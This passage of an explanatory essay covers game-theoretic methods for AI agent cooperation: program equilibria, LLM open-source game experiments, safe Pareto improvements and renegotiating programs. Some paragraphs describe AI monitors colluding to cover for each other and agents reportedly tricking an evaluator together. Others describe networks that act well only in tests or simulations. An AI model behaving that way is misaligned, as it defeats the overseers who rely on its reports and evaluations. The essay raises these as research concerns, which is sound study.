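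Suppose ε is 0.1 and two of these programs meet. The first will usually run the second, which will usually run the first again, but each run has a one in ten chance of cooperating without starting another. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after ten runs on average, and fewer than 3 chains in 100,000 go beyond a hundred runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies the cooperation, and so on back to the start. The programs would run each other forever only if ε were zero in both.

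To see whether defecting pays, suppose that a player submits a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates with probability ε, which gives the defector 0, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives it −2. The defector's average payoff is

ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × (−2) = −2 + 2ε

A program that cooperates gets −1, so defecting is worse when ε is below one half. With ε at 0.1, a defector averages −1.8. Defecting only some of the time is also worse, because a program that cooperates with probability *p* averages −2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds in Oesterheld's version of the game, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4.

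The method can fail with three players. A program that simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, that is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, but it doesn't always reveal whom to punish. If player 2 defects in a simulation, that may only be punishment for player 3.

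Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. If the count is, for example, three, it simulates every program as if the count had been zero, then one, then two, by deleting numbers from the front of the list. It then responds to the simulated actions as if they were the earlier rounds of a repeated game. The simulations always end, because each one has a lower count than the program that started it.

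### Programs by different authors

Cross-play showed how badly separately trained agents can fail together, and programs from two companies might also fail to cooperate if the companies choose different ways of making cooperation safe. Oesterheld proves that FairBot and the simulating program do cooperate. FairBot can prove from the source code that the simulating program will cooperate if FairBot does. It can also prove that it will itself cooperate if it can prove that the simulating program will. By Löb's theorem, these two facts let FairBot prove that the simulating program will cooperate, so both programs cooperate.

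The exact-copy program defects against both of them, and they defect in return, except that the simulating program occasionally cooperates. Another program, PrudentBot, is compatible only under certain settings. It exploits programs that always cooperate, so before cooperating it also requires a proof that its opponent is likely enough to defect against a program that always defects. With ε at 0.1, the simulating program defects against such a program 90% of the time. If PrudentBot requires 95%, it defects and the simulating program usually copies it, even though both settings are reasonable.

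These results are still much better than the cross-play results of many trained agents. But they concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every program's author has the same good outcome in mind.

### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that the players' strategies could produce and that give each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The theorem assumes restrictions that ensure the programs finish running.

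The folk theorem for repeated games requires patient players who meet repeatedly. This one works for a single meeting, because a program can punish a deviation as soon as it reads the other program. It could therefore help when one betrayal would end the relationship.

Reading each other's code lets the companies enforce many different deals but, as before, doesn't settle which one they choose. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, both playing B and both playing S are program equilibria, and so are many wasteful outcomes. If the programs share a source of random numbers, every lottery between B and S is also a program equilibrium.

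Suppose each company writes a program and proposes that both sides submit it. The row company's program plays B against an exact copy of itself, and the column company's plays S against an exact copy of itself. Each punishes any other program by randomising to keep the other side's payoff as low as possible. If each company submits its own program, both programs punish, and the row company averages 1.33 while the column company averages 0.67. These are the payoffs from the game's mixed equilibrium, and both companies would do better if they both submitted either one of the programs.

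Simulation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each company submits a program that plays the company's favourite option with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the other program and copies it. Each program's chain of simulations ends at B about half the time and at S about half the time, depending on which program stops it. The two chains are independent, so the programs choose the same option slightly less than half the time, and the companies' average payoffs are about 1.50 and 0.75. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs would cooperate whenever they didn't simulate, so it wouldn't matter which one stopped the chain.

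Programs that can renegotiate after a clash may reduce such losses, as the next section explains. There are also limits to what simulation can enforce. Cooper and colleagues present programs that use shared random numbers to achieve nearly all the outcomes in the folk theorem. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't achieve all of these outcomes.

### Language models that write and interpret programs

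For a long time, the practical evidence was discouraging. In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Language models understand code much better, which has revived interest in having agents cooperate by reading each other's programs.

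Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To prevent models from relying on telling names such as "TitForTat", they also tested versions with the comments removed and the class names replaced, and versions with every name scrambled. The proportions of correct answers included:

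| Model | Original | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning in steps | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), answering directly | 56.4% | 58.1% | 43.6% |

The better models clearly followed the logic of the code, although they did worse on programs that made random choices. These models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But an agent in a program game would face a harder question, because the other program's behaviour depends on the agent's own code.

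Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. After the first stage, each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents just to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

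All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. A second model, GPT-4o, classified the programs by strategy. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, while the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only type to use feints often. One deceptive agent's program in the Coin Game listed its own possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply to each, and picked the move with the best result.

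The researchers also simulated a population in which the types that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. But the programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of play. Repeating the game for ten rounds could explain much of the cooperation without any code reading. The results show that models can write reasonable strategies and adapt to an opponent's previous program, but they provide less evidence about whether transparency itself produces cooperation.

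Glass's experiment isolates transparency better, because past behaviour plays no role in it. The strategies are short documents in ordinary English, and a language model applies them. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with the other or takes them all. The model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each player takes a turn as dictator, and a player who receives *v* units gets a payoff of ln(1 + *v*). Over the two turns, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

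| | Shares | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **Takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

Glass ran a tournament in which each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself. "Mirror", which shares only with players who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. A strategy that always shares came eighth with 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions, and when Glass repeated them with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, those models made the same decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, respectively, so the ranking doesn't depend much on one model's reading of the strategies.

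The second and third places went to strategies with conflicting ideas of justice. "Cooperation coalition" takes from unconditional sharers because their generosity rewards players who take. "Chivalry" treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish pure takers, but when they meet, each takes from the other, and they get 4.11 each instead of 6.87. They can read each other perfectly but disagree about norms. Yet in Glass's simulations of a whole population, total welfare differs by only 0.3% between the equilibrium that favours one norm and the equilibrium that favours the other.

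The experiment also shows that an interpreter can settle a question the strategies leave open. When Mirror meets Mirror, both sharing and both taking are consistent with the text, and reasoning about what the other would do can't decide between them. The model chose sharing. In one explanation, it compared Mirror to tit-for-tat, which is cooperative by nature. Letting the interpreter choose works well when there is one good outcome. If the two outcomes were B and S, the interpreter's choice would favour one company, so the companies would have a reason to bargain over which interpreter to use.

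Glass's players could not cheat, because the same neutral model applied both documents and a player could not act against its own document. The pool of strategies was also small, and a different pool could change the ranking.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Real agents usually know each other only partly. They might know that they are versions of the same model, for example, or have records of each other's past behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which they call its *caution*. If the total is 0.7, a program with a caution of 0.6 cooperates and one with a caution of 0.8 defects.

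Their experiments use eight programs, including FairBot, its trusting counterpart, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. It ranges from 0, where the information reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies which of the eight programs the opponent is. The information concerns how programs behave in one version of the experiment and how similar their code is in the other.

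With full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating, except in one larger set of ten programs, where 97.5% did. Some of these outcomes depend on an unsolved problem in logic. FairBot sometimes needs a proof that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough for FairBot to find. The main results assume that it can't. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations with the original eight programs reached full cooperation.

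As transparency increased, the change from defection to cooperation was abrupt. When programs had a caution of 0.8 and received information about behaviour, no equilibrium involved any cooperation at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 when the information was about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at full transparency. If FairBot's proofs can be short enough after all, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

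The exact thresholds probably mean little outside this experiment. Each program faces one of eight opponents known in advance, whereas a company could meet an agent unlike any it has considered. The more useful result is that cooperation doesn't always require complete transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues see this mainly as a warning. Some safety methods have AI systems debate or monitor each other so that people can catch bad behaviour. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means collusion against the people who rely on the reports. Transparency that helps two negotiating agents reach a deal could also help two monitors cover for each other. The paper therefore treats what agents can learn about each other as something designers should control.

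As motivation, the paper cites reports that OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. This resembles the cooperation in the model, but the paper doesn't show that the agents cooperated because they could inspect each other.

### When the other system is a neural network

This approach is hard to apply to today's AI systems because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one knows how to read like source code, and a developer can replace those numbers after an inspection. Even complete access may not help learning agents cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other did not settle on cooperation.

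One response is to write the agent's policy in a form that other agents can read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace neural policies with source code and use a language model to interpret it. The model reads the opponent's code and writes a program in response, then revises that program based on its payoffs and whether it runs. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but these don't test how agents handle serious conflicts of interest.

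Language models can only read code approximately, and no general method can verify every possible program. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, approximate reading can be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose an agent tries to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but misjudges its opponent with probability *e*. An opponent that cooperates then averages −1 − 2*e*, and one that defects averages −2 + 2*e*, so cooperating is the better choice as long as *e* is below one quarter. If the agent misjudged opponents as often as o4-mini misjudged the original programs, about 12% of the time, cooperators would average about −1.25 and defectors about −1.75.

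That calculation assumes that mistakes are equally common for both kinds of opponent. A company that wanted to exploit the agent would look for code that seems cooperative but isn't. If the agent misjudged most such programs, the company would benefit from writing them, no matter how well the agent read ordinary code.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes a different action, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. Even detailed information about an opponent is useless if it doesn't restrict what the opponent can do. The theorem also covers a developer who shows one system and deploys another, if the other side can't detect the switch.

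Simulating a network avoids having to read it, but has a similar weakness. The network might recognise that it is in a simulation, cooperate there, and defect in the real game. Against a simulating program with ε at 0.1, a network that does this does better than it would by always cooperating if it recognises more than four in nine simulations, even if it defects in the rest. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing an agent's behaviour in advance has the same problem, because tests constrain an agent only where it can't tell them apart from real situations. Two agents might also base cooperation on how similar they are, without reading any code, as a later section on decision theory discusses.

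The conditions are easiest to meet when the program is small and runs somewhere that neither side controls, as a smart contract can. A company could leave most of a negotiation to a neural network and use a short public program for the final commitment. The other side could read the program and check that it was the one running. The program could bind the company to an equal split of the profits, but it couldn't stop the network from misreporting the profits.

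## Can agents reduce the cost of conflict without agreeing on who should win?

The methods described so far help agents reach a deal, but they all struggle when each side holds out for a different one. Another approach leaves that dispute unresolved and reduces the harm when they fail to agree. For example, Robert Powell's idea is to let a simulated war decide who gets a territory. Nobody has to fight, though the stronger country is still likely to win, and the simulation doesn't settle who deserves the territory.

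*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls a change like this a *safe Pareto improvement*. It changes how the parties play a game and leaves each of them at least as well off, however the original game would have turned out.

### The Demand Game

In their main example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do so with or without an army:

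| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both will arm. Their parliaments leave the rest of the decision to two representatives, Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust more than their own. But even brilliant representatives might both demand the desert, and the countries would then fight a war worth −3 to each.

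The parliaments can give different instructions. They tell Alice and Bob to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to treat mutual demands as if they were worth −3 to each country, although without armies the actual result is worth 1 to each. A contract could pay the representatives according to these figures. Alice and Bob then face the same four pairs of numbers as before, but the countries get:

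| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Alice would have won the desert for Aliceland under the old instructions, she still wins it. The only difference is that a clash no longer causes a war. Each parliament has to make its new instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5.

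If the parliaments could predict how the game would go, a simpler remedy would be to agree that both representatives will refrain. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the countries fight once in 16 games and average 0.75 each. If both refrain, each gets 1, which is also the average under the new instructions. But if each parliament expects its own representative to win, each expects 2, and no agreement can give 2 to both. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for changes that help regardless of what the parliaments expect.

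They still need two assumptions about how the representatives play:

1. They never choose a *strictly dominated* action, one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Removing such an action from the game doesn't change how they play.
2. They play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure (they are *isomorphic*) if one becomes the other when we rename the actions and replace each player's payoff *v* with *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive. Each player can have a different *m* and *b*.

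The first assumption implies that the representatives would have armed, and the second that they would make the same demands with or without armies.

In some games, one party can make both sides better off by acting alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that must agree on which project to work on while sharing a resource. The second robot guards the resource closely because the first would otherwise steal it, and this slows both of them down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second robot's best response is to relax its guard. The robots still disagree about the project, but every possible result of that disagreement is now better for both owners.

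### Token games

The new instructions work only if each country can be sure that the other's representative treats a harmless outcome as a disaster. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this requirement with a *token game*, which the original parties can play themselves. Each party writes an action on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The papers have no effect of their own, but the parties have committed in advance to take specific actions in the real game for each combination of written actions.

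Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving is always better for player 2 than conceding, so by the first assumption player 2 never concedes. But conceding produces 8 points in total, more than any other outcome, and the players can share those points if they can make side payments. The token game replaces every payoff *v* in ordinary Chicken with 0.5*v* + 2.5:

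| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery between both daring and both swerving |

In the lottery, both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, which gives each player

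5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2

No payoff is lower than before, so both players gain or break even whichever outcome they would have reached in the original game.

Conflict has to stay bad enough to leave the players' choices as they were. Suppose the players agreed to share the 8 available points equally after two Dare tokens. Writing "Dare" would then always be the better choice, and each player would get 4. A player who would have won 5 in the original game would be worse off, so the agreement isn't safe. No token game that applies the same formula to both players can raise the crash payoff above −2. The winner's payoff can't fall below 5, which requires 5*m* + *b* ≥ 5, and the total can't exceed 8, which requires 6*m* + 2*b* ≤ 8. Together these make *m* at least ½, and the crash payoff, −9*m* + *b*, is then at most −2.

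This creates an enforcement problem. After two Dare tokens, the players must run a lottery that may end in a real crash, even though both would now prefer to cancel it. A court normally enforces a contract only when one side complains, and here neither would. But if the players expect to cancel the lottery, daring becomes less risky and they will do it more often. The commitment therefore has to hold even when everyone involved wants to drop it.

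### Do people and machines play similar games alike?

There is a good argument for the second assumption when the players maximise their expected payoffs. In the original Chicken game, a player who swerves instead of daring gives up 2 points against an opponent who swerves and saves 10 against one who dares. In the token game, the figures are 1 and 5. Because both figures are halved, a player in either game should dare only if the chance that the opponent dares is below one in six. The same beliefs about the opponent therefore lead to the same best choice, and the two games have the same equilibria.

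However, this doesn't show that players will hold the same beliefs in both games. They may coordinate on something the payoffs don't capture, such as the name of an action or a round number, and a language model may respond to the wording of a game as well as its structure. Learned behaviour can also vary between training runs of the same game. In the 2021 experiments, for example, LOLA agents settled on different deals in different runs. If a company retrained its agent for the token game, the new agent might make a different demand.

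The assumption also conflicts with some ideas of fairness. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose the other option, and nothing if they fail to match. With side payments, a token game can change each of row's payoffs from *v* to 0.5*v* + 2 and leave column's alone, so the deals become worth (4, 1) and (3, 2), and failure becomes worth (2, 0). To produce (3, 2), both players choose B and row pays column 1. To produce (2, 0), they both choose B with probability 2/5 and fail to match otherwise, and column pays row 1 when they choose B. If the players behave as before, the change can't leave either of them worse off.

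But a utilitarian agent no longer has a reason to prefer B, because both deals are now worth 5 in total, whereas S used to be worth 4. Two utilitarian agents that always settled on B could each start choosing between the deals at random, sometimes fail to match, and end up with (2, 0) instead of (4, 1). An egalitarian agent also becomes indifferent, because the smaller gain over failure is now 1 under either deal. Only rules that are invariant to rescaling, such as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, are sure to select the same deal in both games. Safe improvements are attractive because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, but this one could backfire for agents that use the utilitarian or egalitarian rule, two of the four standard ideas of fairness.

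A principal could avoid this by telling its agent to choose tokens using the original numbers. The other side would then need a way to check that the agent was doing so, but token games were supposed to remove that need.

Where the assumptions do hold, we can chain them together. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider someone who must decide which game other people will play without knowing which equilibrium they would choose. The paper compares three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra, dominated action. The second removes that action, so by the first assumption people play it the same way as the first. The third doubles every payoff in the second and adds 4, so by the second assumption people play it the same way too. Doubling a number and adding 4 increases it if the number is above −4, as all the payoffs in the example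 are. The third game is therefore sure to turn out better for both players than the first.

This reasoning also applies to the design of auctions and other institutions, where one set of rules can often lead to several equilibria. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deciding whether a change is safe is hard in general. We can prove that a change isn't safe by finding one way of playing all the games that satisfies the assumptions and makes someone worse off, but to prove that it is safe, we have to rule out every such possibility. With arbitrary assumptions, this problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. But most natural assumptions, including the two above, have a property that makes the problem much easier. Simple steps like the one that links the first game to the third through the second are then enough to find every improvement that follows from the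 assumptions.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment *ex post verifiable* if the other players, or an outside observer, can tell from how the game went whether everyone kept it. A promise to concede and pay 3 is verifiable, but a promise to "care about this outcome as if it were a war" isn't. Courts or the threat of a damaged reputation can enforce verifiable promises. The parties can use standard cryptographic methods to keep their tokens secret until both have chosen, and to toss a coin that neither can rig.

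The simplest verifiable commitment is *disarmament*, a promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether a game has a disarmament that is a safe improvement is NP-complete, so it may be impractical in large games.

Token games are easier to compute, and they don't always require payments. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can back its claim with a navy or just announce it. Claiming the whole seaway is a dominated choice because a country that does so alone provokes international outrage. The countries therefore claim only the disputed part, which leaves them in a game of Chicken. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 2 each, and if both do, they get −10 each.

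If both countries claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, they would get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, compared with 5 when only one sends its navy over the disputed part. The token game uses these dominated outcomes in a lottery that gives the winner 8 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, so that on average the winner gets 5 and the loser gets 2. Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the loser gets 2 instead of 0 and peaceful sharing is worth 3.2 to each country instead of 2. The paper prints −5.5 as the new payoff for war, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can produce with an even chance of war or peaceful sharing.

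Without such unused opportunities, plain token games can do very little. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game they can't produce this kind of improvement if two or more of the payoff pairs that could arise by default are Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal pair has to stay as it is, because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. Each player's new payoff is a straight-line function of the old one, so if two different values stay the same, all of them do. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, (4, 1) and (2, 2) are both Pareto-optimal, so a plain token game can't raise the payoffs from failure, even though both players get 0 when they fail to coordinate.

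### Burning money, paying each other and selling bets

Their 2026 paper gives the players three further powers. The first is to destroy, or "burn", some of their own payoff. This can help because the game keeps its structure only if the payoffs change in the right proportions, and the best available outcome may give one player too much. In one example, player 1's payoffs have to move halfway towards 6 while player 2's stay the same, so (4, 0) has to become (5, 0). The players can reach (5, 5), so player 2 commits to burning 5 points. Player 2 gains nothing and so has no strong reason to take part. In two-player games where a plain token game can't help, burning never helps more than one of the players.

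Side payments are more useful, and they made the improvements in Bach or Stravinsky and in Chicken with Concede possible. The players can divide the total however they like, so all that matters is whether the game can produce a large enough total. There is always an improvement if the highest total in the game is greater than any total the players could reach by default. Otherwise, an improvement exists only if some player gets the same payoff in every default outcome with the highest total. That payoff must also be the best or worst of at least two different payoffs the player could get by default. In Bach or Stravinsky, B has the highest total and gives row its best payoff, 4, so row's other payoffs can rise. Column gets 1 from B, which lies between its other two payoffs, 0 and 2, so column's payoffs can't change.

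The third power is to sell a bet to an outsider. In Chicken without the option to concede, every outcome is worth a total of 6 except a crash, which is worth −18. The players commit that if they both write "Dare", they will both swerve in the real game and each pay 12 to whoever holds a certain security. Each then ends up with 3 − 12 = −9, the same as in a crash, but they avoid the crash and the holder of the security receives 24.

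In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares one time in six, so both dare, and the security pays out, in one game out of 36 on average. Its expected value is therefore 24/36 = 2/3. If an outsider buys it at that price and the players split the money, each player gets an extra 1/3 however the game goes. Their total expected welfare rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game can produce. This is like insurance in reverse, since the players receive money in advance and pay if both dare.

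Only the outsider has to estimate how likely a clash is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld see no problem with this, because the outsider has no stake in the game beforehand. After the sale, however, the outsider profits from conflict, so the scheme requires that the outsider can't influence the players. It also requires that the players don't commit to aggressive strategies before the sale to raise the price, and that they learn nothing about each other from the price, which a third party can keep secret until the game is over. If nobody is willing to bet, two groups playing separate games can exchange securities instead.

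All these payments assume that the parties can transfer money without loss and never run out of it. That may be realistic for two companies in a commercial dispute, but no country could pay a sum large enough to hurt it as much as a nuclear war would.

### How often an improvement exists

To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing each payoff at random between 0 and 1. They compared token games with delegation as in the Demand Game and with simply agreeing on one outcome that beats everything the players could reach by default. The percentages of games with an improvement were:

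| Method | Some improvement exists | Each player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Delegation with new goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Delegation with new goals and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments look far better than the rest, but in 33% of all games they could benefit only one player. They are only slightly ahead of delegation with payments if we compare how often both players can gain. A player with nothing to gain might still agree, but it might also demand a share of the gains or decide that the arrangement isn't worth the trouble.

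The rates depend on how many actions we can safely rule out. If we assume that players also avoid any action that does worse than some random mixture of other actions, the rate rises to 51.6% for token games with payments and to 13.5% for plain token games. Real disputes differ from random games. They often have a disastrous outcome that everyone wants to avoid, which gives the parties more to gain, but they may not contain an unused action worth as much as conceding in the example above.

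### Programs that renegotiate

The second assumption is unnecessary if the players can prove what they would have done by default. They can then agree on a better replacement for each wasteful outcome without playing a new game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works whenever default play could lead to an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal. Such proof is hard for people to provide, but in a program game, each program's code shows what it would have done.

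DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use this fact to build programs that renegotiate. They also drop the idea that the parties can't form beliefs about each other. Each party assigns probabilities to the programs the other might submit and chooses the best reply, and these beliefs may be wrong. A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a list that proposes a replacement for each outcome. It works as follows:

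1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it just runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up its own proposed replacement for that outcome, and the other program's.
4. If the two proposals are the same, it plays its part in the replacement. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

In the paper's example, two AI assistants, each a program submitted by its principal, are scheduling a meeting. If both choose slot 1, the principals get 3 and 1. If both choose slot 2, they get 1 and 3. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and if the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may think the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, and therefore submit a program that always chooses that principal's favourite slot. The programs then choose slots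 1 and 2, and the principals don't meet. If both programs also propose replacing any mismatch with slot 3, the principals meet in that slot and get 1 each.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each party does at least as well with some renegotiating version of any program it was considering, so being willing to renegotiate need not weaken its position. The main condition is that the party expects no punishment for renegotiating, meaning it believes that when no renegotiation takes place, the other program will treat its renegotiating program the same way it would treat the default alone. The proof also assumes that a party prefers to renegotiate when otherwise indifferent.

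They then prove that each party can count on a minimum payoff, which is the lowest it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. The pair of minimum payoffs is called the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the scheduling game it is (1, 1), since each principal gets 1 by giving in to the other's demand. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, each party does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate to this point, so both can expect at least these payoffs without first agreeing on a particular improvement.

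In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, row's lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome is 2 and column's is 1, so the floor is (2, 1). This is a large improvement on the (0, 0) that two stubborn tit-for-tat agents got in this game. Renegotiation therefore guarantees the payoffs that Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues derived as an upper limit for two sides that each hold out for their favourite deal.

It can't guarantee more than that, though. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in mixed-motive games the parties can always hold beliefs that leave them no better off than the floor, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. If each is confident enough that the other will give way, neither has a reason to make a more generous offer.

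The setting is also idealised. Both parties know all the payoffs, each can read the other's program exactly, and they submit their programs independently. The programs must finish running and be able to recognise one another as renegotiating programs.

### Choosing among improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised from the start that a game may have several safe improvements and that the parties may disagree about which to use. In Chicken with side payments, for instance, one token game might give most of the benefit to player 1 and another to player 2. The parties might then have to bargain over which token game to use, and that bargaining could also fail.

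How serious this is depends on the method. For every game in which each player could gain, the 2026 experiments checked whether the players would want the same improvement. When they didn't, the experiments measured how much of the largest gain available to it a player would still get by accepting the other's favourite improvement, and how much it would get under the Nash bargaining rule:

| Method | Players want different improvements | Gain from the other's favourite | Gain under the Nash rule |
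|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation with new goals | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| Delegation with new goals and payments | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| Plain token game | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 63% | 9% | 62% |

Delegation can improve outcomes in more games when the players can pay each other, but payments also give them more to argue about, since any gain can go to either side. Without payments, the players seldom disagree about how to use delegation. These figures probably understate the difficulty of agreeing, because the experiments treated all default outcomes as equally likely and assumed that each player knew how much the other would gain. In practice, how much a party gains from an improvement depends on what it privately expects to happen otherwise, and it has reason to misrepresent that expectation.

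Even so, bargaining over improvements is less dangerous than bargaining over the original prize. If the parties can't agree on an improvement, they play the original game and lose only the improvement, as long as the argument doesn't change how they play. A player who accepts the other's favourite improvement still gains on average. The payoff floor also helps, because it doesn't require the parties to settle on one improvement in advance. According to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, each party can offer a set of fallbacks, none of which gives the other side more than it would have got by conceding completely. The idea is that the other side then has no reason to hold out for a fallback, and that the two sets will overlap.

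The scheduling game shows the weak point in this argument. Without renegotiation, a principal that insists on its favourite slot gets 3 if the other gives way and 0 if the other also insists. Giving way when the other insists yields 1, so insisting is risky. Once the programs fall back to slot 3 after a clash, insisting yields 3 or 1, so a principal loses nothing by it. If both therefore always insist, each gets 1. That is more than the 0.75 each would average in the equilibrium where they choose randomly between slots 1 and 2, but less than the 2 each would average by tossing a coin to choose between those slots. Renegotiation leaves everyone at least as well off only if they make the same demands as they would have without it.

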